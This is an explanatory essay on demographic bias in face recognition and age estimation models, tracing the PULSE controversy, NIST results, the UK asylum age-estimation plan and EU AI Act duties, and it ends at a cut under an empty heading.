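# When a model's demographic bias must be disclosed and when it must be corrected before use: the case of face images

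## What it means to call a model biased

Face analysis software takes a photograph of a face and produces an output such as an estimated age, a sharper picture, or a score for how alike two faces are. Most of this software now runs on machine learning models, which developers fit to large collections of example photographs and then apply to new faces. A model's generalisation is how well it performs on cases outside its training collection. Many models generalise better to some groups of people than to others, and people commonly call these models biased. But "biased" can mean several different things, and they do not all call for the same response.

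Facial age estimation is a useful case because the technology is both tested in research and planned for government use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that companies submit and publishes the results. According to the UK Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), NIST uses about 11 million images from US visas, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The best average error on visa photographs has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1. Error rates are almost always higher for female faces, and accuracy also varies with image quality, age and place of origin. In April 2026 NIST published figures for a system from the German company Cognitec, which Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* then analysed. Treated as a research result, such figures show how far an algorithm generalises, and the duty is to measure the gaps and publish them.

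In May 2026 the Home Office named Cognitec as its supplier, as Lighthouse Reports also recorded. Border officers would consult an age estimate when they doubt that an asylum seeker is a child. Jha (2026) explains in *Classified Before Heard* that a teenager whom officers wrongly class as an adult goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and can challenge the decision only through judicial review. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that the opposite mistake may put children at risk by placing an adult among them.

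A stronger duty applies here. The data behind the tool must represent the people it will process, and its operator must correct any harmful gap or not use the tool. A leaked Home Office report from April 2025, described in WIRED's *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*, already gives reason to think a gap exists. The report covered seven algorithms and more than 2.5 million images. The best-performing algorithm, which the report did not name, showed "substantial deviations" on Sub-Saharan Africans and on average estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) cites the Home Office's tests as grounds for scrapping the plan. The Home Office replies that officers will still make the decision and that it will test the algorithms further.

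### Three senses of the word

The technical sense comes from a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, set it out in symbols. A developer has N examples, each with an input xᵢ (say, a photograph) and a correct answer yᵢ (an age). Training searches a set of allowed functions, Ω, for the function f with the smallest total error:

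L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples perfectly, but most of them fail on new examples. The developer therefore has to restrict the set of candidate functions, Ω, and the preference this creates is called inductive bias. If Ω is too wide, the model fits noise, and if it is too narrow, the model misses real patterns. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives a simple example, a straight line fitted to data that follow the curve y = x². For the points at x = −1, 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is flat, at y = 2/3, and misses all three. More data from the same curve will not help, because a straight line cannot follow a curve. Nobody is at fault for inductive bias as such, since a model without any could not generalise.

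The second sense of bias is a difference in group error rates, meaning the share of cases from each demographic group that a system gets wrong. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST's large study of face recognition, uses the neutral term "demographic differential". A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a set value, the match threshold. The study notes that scores can run higher in one group than another without consequence, as long as the difference does not push any pair across the threshold. Differences that do have consequences are still common. *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) describes the demographic biases of current models as significant, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026)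 reports the same of NIST's latest results.

The third sense of bias is unfair treatment, which is the usual meaning in law and in newspapers. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, which is unfair when people lose equal treatment or opportunity because of attributes such as race, sex or age.

A difference in error rates does not by itself show whether anyone was treated unfairly, because the effect of an error depends on how the system is used. Suppose a system more often fails to match two photographs of the same person when that person is old. At an office door, Grother and colleagues point out, a second attempt usually solves the problem. In a search for passport fraud, the same failure helps the fraudster, while a false match could lead to an accusation, detention or deportation. Treatment can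 also be unfair when error rates are equal. Jha argues that the age estimator's place in the asylum process is a problem apart from its accuracy, because it is used before a social worker is involved and usually before a lawyer is. That objection would still apply if the estimator had identical error rates for every nationality.

### How group differences enter a model

The formula for L(f), a sum with one term per photograph, connects inductive bias to unequal error. If nineteen photographs in twenty show members of one group, so do nineteen terms in twenty, and training keeps whatever features reduce error on those terms. Some of those features will work less well on other faces. *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* found that VGG-Face, a well-known recognition network whose training identities were 87.2% white and 2.3% Asian, identified white faces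 significantly better than Asian ones. Grother and colleagues found high false positive rates on East Asian faces in most algorithms but low rates in a number of algorithms from Chinese developers, as one would expect if training data were much of the cause.

Bias can come from the photographs themselves as well as from the training data. Photographs carry different amounts of information for different groups, partly because of lighting. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 mugshot-style photographs on a scale from 0 to 255. The average was 139 for African-American men and 144 for African-American women, compared with 188 for white men and 191 for white women. When two photographs of different people were both too dark or both too bright, there was less detail to tell them apart, and false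 matches rose. With the open-source matcher ArcFace, the false match rate for African-American women rose from 0.33% on pairs with medium exposure to 0.49% on under-exposed pairs. For white men, it rose from about 0.010% to 0.026% when both images were strongly over-exposed.

At medium exposure, ArcFace's false match rate for African-American women was still about 34 times the rate for white men, while the ratio for a commercial matcher on the same photographs was under three. Better lighting would help both matchers, but most of ArcFace's gap must have other causes. It is also unclear how much skin tone itself matters. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports one study of eleven photo kiosks in which darker skin reflectance was associated with lower similarity between images of the same person, and another experiment suggesting that darker skin was not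 the driving cause of lower accuracy for African Americans.

Hair, make-up and face shape also affect accuracy. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used software to mark which pixels in each photograph showed face and which showed hair, neck or clothing. Women's photographs showed less face on average, because hair more often covered women's ears and cheeks and because men's and women's heads differ in size and shape. The researchers then paired each woman's photograph with a man's that showed nearly the same area of face, and ran the same matcher again. In the mugshot collections, the rate of missed matches between photographs of the same woman dropped to the men's level or slightly below. In a collection of Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but did not close. Balancing the images for make-up improved the women's results further.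 The matcher still falsely matched different women more often than different men, and a clustering experiment suggested that this is because two women's faces are on average more alike than two men's.

Signs of age also affect face recognition; Grother and colleagues found more false positives among children and the elderly. An age estimator relies entirely on these signs. It is trained to associate facial patterns with the known ages of people in its training photographs. If those patterns tend to appear earlier or later in a group that the photographs barely cover, the model's estimates for that group will be systematically too high or too low.

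### Why one overall error figure can mislead

Published results often give a single error rate for everyone. That number is an average, weighted by who happened to be in the test. If p is a group's share of the people and e is its group error rate, then

overall error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

with one term for each of the k groups. Suppose a model gets 2% of cases wrong in group A and 12% in group B, and that the test set is 90% A and 10% B. The overall error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. Now an agency adopts the model. Its population of use, meaning the people whose faces the deployed system will process, is 40% A and 60% B. The overall error there is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%. The model has not changed, but the 3% figure no longer describes it.

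The choice between models can flip as well. Compare the first model with a second that gets 5% wrong in both groups:

| | Error, group A | Error, group B | Overall, test set (90/10) | Overall, population of use (40/60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Second model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A buyer who looked only at the test set would pick the wrong model. Similarly, *NIST age estimation results* (Singal, 2026) reports that the ranking of age-estimation algorithms shifts with the weight given to each age, with demographics and with image resolution. A reader also can't work out each group's error rate from the overall figure. On the 90/10 test set, an overall error rate of 3% could mean 3% in both groups, or no errors in A and 30% in B.

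The calculation assumes that only the groups' shares change between the test and the new setting, but each group's error rate often changes too. Grother and colleagues ran recognition algorithms on police mugshots, which are taken with a standard set-up, and on border-crossing photographs, which fall short of image standards. On mugshots, the algorithms most often failed to link two images of the same person when that person was Asian or American Indian, and least often when the person was white or African American. On border photographs, failures were generally highest for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Both the size of the gap and the group with the most failures therefore changed. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, cameras alone can cause such effects if they expose dark or fair skin poorly or are not adjusted for very tall or very short people.

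Age estimation has the same weakness. According to Jha's summary of the journalists' analysis, the system in the leaked evaluation classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults from images of the lower quality typical at a border.

The assumption can fail even when the cameras stay the same if the mix of ages changes, because a group's error rate is an average over its members. Suppose group B's 12% error rate in the test combines 8% for the young, who are two-thirds of the group, and 20% for the old. If two-thirds of group B are old in the population of use, the group's rate becomes 16% and the overall error rate rises from 8% to 10.4%. Anyone applying the formula to a new setting therefore needs to measure the group error rates there, as well as the population shares.

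### Representative data and balanced data

"Representative" is ambiguous. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, distinguish a sample that mirrors the population's proportions from one that covers its variety, whatever the proportions. Among 108 papers that introduced datasets at one 2021 conference track, they found that 66 appealed to coverage, 15 appealed to mirroring, and 10 simply asserted representativeness (a paper could do more than one).

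For a decision about deployment, covering every group adequately matters more than matching the population's proportions. From here on, "representative" data are data that cover the population the model will be used on, in real conditions of use, with enough cases of each group to train or test on. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) describes a similar sense, in which there is enough data to predict accurately for members of every relevant group. A sample that only matches the population's proportions can fall short of this. If a group makes up 2% of travellers, a proportional sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them, too few to estimate their error rate precisely.

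Balanced data contain equal numbers from each group, whatever the groups' shares in the population. A balanced test set gives a decent sample for estimating each group's error rate, and the tester can then put the real population shares into the formula. But a balanced set of studio portraits does not represent people whom officers photograph on arrival from a small boat. Balance on one attribute can also hide a shortage on another. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) audited widely used face datasets with a ten-step skin tone scale and found that none, including those built for fairness testing, had a significant presence of the five darkest tones.

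Balanced training data also does not guarantee equal error rates. Albiero and colleagues recount an earlier experiment with training sets ranging from all male to all female. The even split did not produce equal accuracy for men and women. A set that was three-quarters female came closest, though it generally did not give the best accuracy.

### Research artefact, released model, deployed system

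A research artefact is a model that its makers use only to answer a question and report the result. Most of the algorithms in NIST's 2019 study were close to this, because companies submitted them as prototypes that were not necessarily for sale as finished products. A released model is one that other people can obtain and run. Anyone can download ArcFace's trained weights, for example, and its makers can't control whose faces it then processes. PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated face into a sharp one, had also been released when it set off a dispute in 2020 over whether researchers owe the public the same care as product makers do.

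Deployment is the use of a system on real people, with consequences for them. A deployed system includes the model, the cameras, the match threshold, the staff and the procedure for handling errors. This is why Grother and colleagues tell owners to "know their algorithm" and to measure its accuracy on their own operational images.

By this definition, the UK Home Office has not yet deployed its age estimator. It is testing the technology through 2026 and plans to bring it to the border in 2027. Deployment will begin when an officer first consults an estimate of a real arrival's age, even though the officer still makes the decision.

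## Deciding whether disclosure is enough

On 19 June 2020 a Twitter user shared a demo that let anyone try PULSE on their own pictures. The next day another user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a sharp picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He said PULSE relied on a network trained mainly on white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. He added that engineers should be more concerned about this than researchers, because the consequences of bias are far worse "in a deployed product than in an academic paper". Andrey Kurenkov, then a PhD student at Stanford, collected the replies in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), published by The Gradient.

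LeCun's remark places a stronger duty on those who deploy a model than on researchers. Most of his critics accepted that bias does more damage in a product, but they disagreed about what that meant for researchers.

### The case for disclosure alone

LeCun wrote in short posts and never set out the full argument, but others in the discussion filled in much of it. To show that a new method improves on an old one, researchers have to run both on the same dataset, and many standard datasets are skewed. New data are expensive, and one commenter warned that research would suffer if every researcher had to acquire a purpose-built dataset. Xiang (2024) sees strong moral arguments for large, diverse and representative datasets, but says that how to collect them in practice is an unsolved problem.

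A proof of concept also harms nobody directly. PULSE invents faces of people who don't exist, and its makers at Duke University said that it could not identify anyone. No one lost a job or faced arrest because of its output. Besides, a researcher with a general method often doesn't know who will use it, or on whom, so there is no definite population for the data to represent. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, acknowledges part of this in its 2026 author guidelines, which say that most papers offer general-purpose methods and that real-world effects are hard to attribute to any one paper because they often build up from many.

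On this view, scientists should tell the public honestly what their work covers. The same commenter suggested two labels for papers like PULSE: the model was trained on a convenience sample that doesn't represent real conditions, and anyone who uses it does so at their own risk.

This argument is good when nobody builds on the paper. For other work, it assumes that the researchers have looked for the gap they are supposed to disclose, and that later users will read the disclosure and act on it.

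### What the critics replied

PULSE's makers had not checked it for racial bias. They tested it on a standard collection of celebrity photographs, and co-author Sachit Menon told The Register that 90% of the photographs were of white people (*Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases*, 2020). His co-author Alex Damian said that a test set with more people of colour would have exposed the problem. In The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, called the failure to test for this astounding negligence and said that people of colour are not "edge cases" for authors to forget. If a model's developers never measure its errors by group, readers can't learn from a statement of scope how large any gap is, so a duty to disclose has to include a duty to test.

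Raji also argued that research sets the norms for products. She said LeCun ran an industry lab that regularly tried to turn its research into products, and she could not understand how someone in that position failed to acknowledge that influence. LeCun answered that he had never said or even hinted that research plays no role in setting norms, and he pointed to the AI fairness and safety groups he had helped set up.

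Alex Polozov wrote that researchers often design models without considering bias and then release them for others to embed as they see fit. David Ha of Google, whose comment appears in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), said that as long as the field measures progress on biased data, its methods will take on those biases. For example, on a test set that is 90% group A and 10% group B, a design change that removes one percentage point of error in A improves the overall score even if it adds eight points in B (0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 8). Other researchers then copy the change because of its better score, so asking engineers to retrain on better data does not solve the problem.

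There is some evidence of how widely published research is reused. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023) linked more than 19,000 computer vision papers to more than 23,000 later patents that cite them. In an annotated sample of 200 papers and patents, 90% enabled the extraction of data about humans, and 68% specifically about bodies or body parts. Later work by Abeba Birhane and colleagues found a fivefold increase in the number of papers linked to surveillance patents, according to a summary by Trinity College Dublin. A patent citation shows that somebody drew on the research, but not that they reproduced a model's performance gaps between demographic groups. *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, tracing unequal failures in working systems to free software that anyone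 can build on.

Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected to LeCun's diagnosis: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." LeCun replied that he had not done that. In a 17-post thread, he listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its training objective, and how people deploy it. He maintained that PULSE's bias clearly came from the data, and that data are the main source of bias in modern systems because those systems learn their own features. The computer scientist Charles Isbell answered that this framing takes responsibility away from an algorithm's designer and makes it harder for the engineer to understand the implications of later decisions. If he is right, a disclosure that lists only the make-up of the dataset omits information the engineer needs.

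Much of the quarrel was about tone. LeCun asked for a "non-emotional" discussion, which many readers took as condescending to Gebru, a Black woman and an expert on the subject. He later said he was sorry that the way he communicated had become the story, and Gebru replied that it had become the story because it was part of a pattern of marginalisation. Her substantive point, made in a tutorial quoted in VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, was that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics. LeCun partly acknowledged this by listing deployment as his fifth cause of bias, but his proposed remedy, equalising how often each category appears in training, addresses only the model.

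Vidushi Marda went further and called for a fundamental reconsideration of the institutions and individuals that design, develop and deploy such tools. She wrote that the white faces were not an argument for more diverse datasets or better accuracy. Her view raises the possibility that, for a particular system, neither disclosure nor correction is the right answer.

In *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*, Fabian Offert asked why the researchers had used faces at all. He quoted Duke's own press release, which described faces as only a proof of concept for a technique that could sharpen pictures in medicine, microscopy, astronomy and satellite imaging. Faces are easy to obtain and align, and they make impressive results, but he thought the responsibility that comes with them outweighs these advantages. Menon and Damian said they had chosen the celebrity collection because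 it was a common benchmark for this kind of task, so a demonstration on satellite images would have been harder to compare with earlier work. That helps explain the experiments in the paper, but it is a weaker reason for giving the public a face demo.

### What conference codes ask in 2026

Conferences have since written some of these points into their rules. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. It no longer requires a separate section, but under the code of ethics in its current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors should "assess and communicate" how far their datasets represent the intended population, and support any claim of diverse or universal coverage with evidence. The code doesn't specify whether the data should mirror that population's proportions or cover its variety, so an author could satisfy it with too few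 cases from smaller groups. Authors should also inspect models and data for bias against protected groups, and any licence should state intended uses and limits. If a model carries a high risk of misuse, they should release it with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist* adds that a paper's claims should match how far its results can be expected to generalise.

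Under CVPR's guidelines, authors who work with human data should ask whether the dataset represents the diversity of the community where they intend the method to be deployed. ECCV, another computer vision conference, uses the same wording. CVPR also has a rule close to Offert's argument. If a harmful application is incidental to a paper's contribution, authors should replace it with another. The guidelines' extreme example is classifying birds instead of ethnicities. If the application and the contribution are inseparable, authors should critically examine whether the merits outweigh the harms.

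IEEE FG's *FG 2025 Ethical Impact Statement Guidelines* (2025), written for a conference on face and gesture recognition, are stricter. They require an ethical impact statement in every main-track paper and expressly include early, proof-of-concept work, on the grounds that many safeguards work best from the start. They also warn that readers may assume a result from one region holds everywhere.

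Enforcement is light at the two larger conferences. CVPR expects to reject papers on ethical grounds only in exceptional circumstances. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication for a violation, but its call for ethics reviewers describes ethics review as a second round held mainly when the programme committee flags a concern, and leaves acceptance entirely to the main review (NeurIPS, 2026). None of the codes sets a maximum gap between groups or bars a paper simply because its data are unrepresentative. They mostly call for the honest statement of scope that LeCun's position implies, but they also call for researchers to do the checking before publication, as his critics wanted. The codes bind only authors, so companies that later use the model don't have to follow them unless a licence requires them to.

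### A procedure for deciding

None of these critics or codes gives a complete test for when disclosure is enough, so the procedure below combines their points into four questions. It assumes that the use itself is acceptable, which is a separate question.

1. Whose faces will the system process? CVPR's question about the community of deployment and Raji's remark about edge cases both belong here. For a public release the answer may be "anyone", in which case the tests have to cover a very wide range of people.
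2. What does an error cost them? This is the sound part of LeCun's distinction. The answer should cover each kind of error, since a false match and a missed match can hurt different people.
3. Can they refuse, or appeal? The codes ask about consent mainly for people whose photographs are in a dataset. The same question applies to people on whom someone uses the system. A traveller who can walk over to a staffed desk is much better placed than an asylum seeker whose only challenge is judicial review.
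4. Who can reuse the release? Polozov's point about embedding belongs here, and so do NeurIPS's licences and CVPR's suggestion of gated release, meaning access only for approved users.

If a model's output affects no one and its release gives others little they could use harmfully, the makers should test it by group and disclose the results. If others could reuse the release where errors would seriously harm people, the makers should also restrict its use through licence terms, gated access or by keeping the model's weights private. If a system makes serious errors about people who can't easily refuse it or get mistakes corrected quickly, its operator must correct any harmful gap between groups or not deploy it. An operator who hasn't measured the gap has the same duty as one who has found it, because no one else is as well placed to test the system in the conditions where it is used.

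Some deployed systems do not reach that last threshold. If an error only means the person has to try once more, and there is a manual alternative, disclosure may be enough. But small inconveniences add up when the same people face them every day, so the operator should count repeated failures as well as single ones.

### Four cases

| Case | Whose faces | Cost of an error | Refusal or appeal | Who can reuse it | Outcome |
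|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark paper | People in the test images | A wrong result in a table | Not at issue | Other researchers, as a method | Disclose |
| Public demo | Anyone in a picture that a user uploads | Misrepresentation, insult | Only the uploader can refuse | Anyone, if the code is open | Disclose and restrict use |
| Open weights adopted by a vendor | The vendor's users, such as exam candidates | Suspicion of cheating | Hard to refuse; review comes later | Anyone | Authors: disclose and restrict use. Vendor: correct or do not deploy |
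| Police contract | People in searches and in the database | Investigation, arrest | No refusal; appeal comes late | The force, within the contract | Correct or do not deploy |

The first case is a paper that proposes a new face detector, a program that finds faces in a picture, and tests it on the standard WIDER FACE dataset. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) labelled images from that dataset by ethnicity and sex. The two largest of the eight resulting groups hold 71% of the images, and each of the other six holds less than 7%. An author can use such labels to report a detection rate for each group. The 2020 discussion produced other steps that cost no money, such as giving more weight to under-represented examples in training, comparing how different weightings affect accuracy and bias, and stating what would have to change before anyone used the method in production.

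These steps may not remove the gap. *WIDER-FAIR* reviews earlier studies, which found that darker-skinned people tend to be at a disadvantage no matter how researchers balance the dataset. Those studies disagree about whether face detectors work better on men or on women, so an author can't just borrow another study's figures. A paper with a known gap is still fit to publish if it reports the gap and claims no more than the tests support. If the authors also release a trained model, they need to answer the fourth question again.

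A public demo affects people who never chose to take part. Users ran PULSE on photographs of Obama, the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Robert Ness, a machine learning scientist, ran the code on his own picture and got a face skewed towards white features. PULSE's makers later added a section on bias to their paper, along with a model card, a short structured statement of the model's limits. Kurenkov rightly thought this was well done, but it came after the pictures had spread, and for a demo this work should be done before launch.

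It is less clear how much a restriction can achieve. Offert expected the police to use such tools whatever the disclaimers said. The Verge considered surveillance use unlikely because the faces are imaginary, but added that huge technical flaws had not stopped police from adopting technology before. Makers have the most control over a demo that runs on their own server, because they can limit it or take it down. They can't do that with code that others have already copied. Closing everything off would also have had a drawback, since outsiders found the bias within a day of the demo's appearance, after the makers had missed it. A trial with a varied group of testers before launch might have found it just as quickly.

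Proctorio, whose exam software watches students through their webcams, is a documented case involving open weights. In *Setting the Record Straight*, the company says it chose the face detector in OpenCV, a free software library, ten years earlier because it was the most lightweight option of its type. A report in the AI Incident Database describes how a student, Akash Satheesan, identified the program's detector and found that it failed to recognise Black faces more than half the time. Students bear the consequences of these failures. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* explains that exam programs often flag an undetected face to the instructor as "suspicious". The instructor can review the flag, but the review helps only if the instructor knows how often the detector fails, and a student who needs the grade can hardly refuse the software.

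Proctorio disputes the finding. It says its auditors found no measurable bias, and that FairFace, a dataset used in the critical tests, is unsuitable because it contains composite images and photographs of photographs. The objection is reasonable in principle, since error rates do change with the conditions in which pictures are taken. But a mismatched dataset can also hide a gap. Cook and colleagues tested three open-source detectors, two of them from OpenCV, on a varied group of participants in realistic scenarios. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias*, detection failed in 0.28% of cases for people with the lightest skin and in 24.34% for people with the darkest. On a more curated dataset, the difference disappeared. A test on students at their own webcams, with results for each skin tone, would settle the argument about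 Proctorio.

The library's maintainers and the vendor have different duties. Maintainers who learn of such a gap should publish it and warn against using the detector on the public. One of the study's conclusions was that software libraries should drop the outdated detectors. The vendor knows who its users are and how a flag can affect them, so it has to correct the gap or stop using the detector, whatever the library's documentation says. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) compared academic and commercial detectors, partly because companies build their own systems on open-source models. A buyer can use such comparisons to ask whether a vendor has improved on the free version.

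Finally, suppose a police force is about to sign a contract for face recognition software that searches a database of photographs for a suspect. A false match can lead to an investigation or an arrest. Nobody can opt out of the search, and people can contest a match only afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* holds that face recognition has already caused significant harms. Publishing the software's error rates does not help someone who has been wrongly arrested. Before signing, the force needs results for each demographic group, measured on the force's own images and at its own match threshold. It also needs the right to suspend the system until the vendor has fixed any harmful gap between groups. By June 2020, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had agreed to halt or end sales of face recognition to the police. According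 to VentureBeat, a major part in this was played by research by Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, which had found that commercial face analysis was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

### Uses that equal error rates would not justify

A police force could eliminate the gap in its software's error rates and still treat people unequally. Suppose a city has 900,000 residents in group A and 100,000 in group B. For both groups, 1% of searches for people who are not in the database still return a match (the false positive identification rate). If officers run 5,000 such searches on each group, each group gets 50 false matches. That is about 6 per 100,000 residents in group A and 50 per 100,000 in group B. A resident of group B is nine times as likely to come under false suspicion because officers choose to search for group B residents at nine times the rate.

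This is one reason several critics consider equal error rates too narrow a goal. The NeurIPS tutorial *Beyond Fairness in Machine Learning* objects that "fairness" has come to mean equal model performance across groups, which leaves out how communities are excluded from a technology's development and affected by its use. Gebru (2024) argues in *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision* that fairness analysis helps uncover and reduce only a narrow set of harms. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* warns that work on removing bias can draw attention away from other, possibly more serious harms.

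In some uses, a more accurate model does more harm. The NeurIPS code says that surveillance should not be used to predict race, sexuality or other protected characteristics, and it makes no exception for accurate systems. A government trying to pick out members of a persecuted minority on the street would do more damage with an accurate classifier than with a poor one, so correcting the classifier's errors on that minority would help the government persecute them.

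Anyone using the four questions should therefore first ask whether the use would be acceptable if the error rates were equal. If it would not, the system should stay out of use, even with better data or fuller disclosure. People will disagree about which uses are acceptable, and CVPR acknowledges that it may not be possible to draw a bright line between ethical and unethical applications. Testing the software can't settle that disagreement. But software should still be tested even when people object to its use, because a police force may go ahead anyway, and any unmeasured gap in error rates would then affect the people it searches for.

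## What the law requires of a face system in use

The law only partly prevents an operator from answering the four questions badly or never asking them. Several of the relevant duties have not yet taken effect, others bind only public bodies or a single company, and most do not specify how large a gap between groups is too large.

### Research and open release under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. When a police force buys face recognition software, the software company is the provider and the force is the deployer.

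Article 2 has two exclusions for research, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces in their current form. The Act does not apply to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service. A laboratory can therefore train a face model on a skewed dataset, measure its errors and publish them without any duty under the Act to correct the bias. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, according to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu. In practice, that means codes like those of NeurIPS and CVPR.

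The Act's exemption for work done before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a trial on travellers at a border has to meet the Act's separate rules for such tests. Using a commercial face matcher in a university study does not make it exempt either.

Free and open-source systems are exempt too, unless someone markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. The transparency rules include a duty to mark generated images. If PULSE's makers launched their demo in the EU today, they might have to mark its faces as artificial, but the mark would not disclose the program's bias.

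The Act treats the free face detector in exam software much as the earlier procedure does. Article 25 requires a company that builds a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help they will give. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps an exemption for people who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose models, under an open-source licence. The detector's maintainers therefore have no obligations to the exam company under that article, and the company has to meet the high-risk requirements itself.

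The amended article also covers a company that turns someone else's finished system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then tell the new provider about known limitations and failures, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This is odd, because a provider that knows of a serious gap can restrict the use of its system and not disclose the gap.

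### Representative data and notice to deployers

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and testing data that are "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting. The article sets no minimum number of cases for each group.

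Providers must also examine their data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate" them. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring correction, but mitigating a bias means reducing it, and some may remain. The article also addresses bias in data, while some demographic gaps have other causes, such as the way hair covers women's faces in photographs.

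According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, a provider that trains and tests its system on data reflecting the setting of use should be presumed to comply with the relevant data requirement. This gives providers a reason to collect data where the system will be used. The presumption concerns how well the data fit that setting, so a provider that benefits from it would still have to deal with any large gap it finds between groups.

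To look for bias, a tester may need to record people's race or ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The 2026 amendment moved an existing permission to do this into a new Article 4a. The permission had covered only providers of high-risk systems, and the amendment extended it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other systems and models. The conditions are strict, and the article expressly creates no obligation for the newly included organisations to look for bias. A police force may therefore use such data to check a face matcher, but Article 4a does not require it to.

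The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to disclose, in the system's instructions, its intended purpose, the accuracy the provider has measured and any known circumstances that could change that accuracy. "When appropriate", the instructions must also give performance for the specific groups on whom the system is to be used. A face recognition company would find it hard to argue that group results were not appropriate, because Recital 54, in the copy published by DATUREX, gives biased results by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability as the reason for classing remote identification as high-risk.

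These instructions go to the deployer. Article 13 does not entitle the people whose faces the system processes to any information, so a suspect's lawyer would have to get the figures some other way.

### Which face systems are high-risk

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people against a database without their active involvement, typically at a distance. It excludes one-to-one verification, where the system only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

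Under the European Commission's *Biometrics*, a system that searches for a burglary suspect using a picture from a private security camera is high-risk, but one that unlocks a phone or logs a user in to a bank is not. *Biometrics* also excludes a camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned visitors, because people actively step in front of it. That exclusion is hard to defend on the grounds used here, since a false match could keep an innocent visitor out whether or not they stepped forward.

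Exam software may be partly covered. Annex III includes systems that monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests, and a program that flags an undetected face as suspicious fits that description. But the Commission places the identity check for an online exam outside the biometric category.

At borders, the list covers systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except for the verification of travel documents. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph would normally fall under that exception. A program that checks whether a passport photograph is acceptable does not identify anyone, and does not clearly fit any entry on the list.

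Age estimation is also hard to classify. The Commission does not treat age as a sensitive attribute, so a camera that estimates age at an EU border is not high-risk for that reason alone. It could be high-risk if officials use the estimate to assess the risk a person poses. An estimator used on asylum seekers might also come under a separate entry for tools that help officials examine asylum applications. These rules would not bind the Home Office at a British port, but an EU government with the same plan would have to work out which entry applied.

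The Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

### When the EU duties begin

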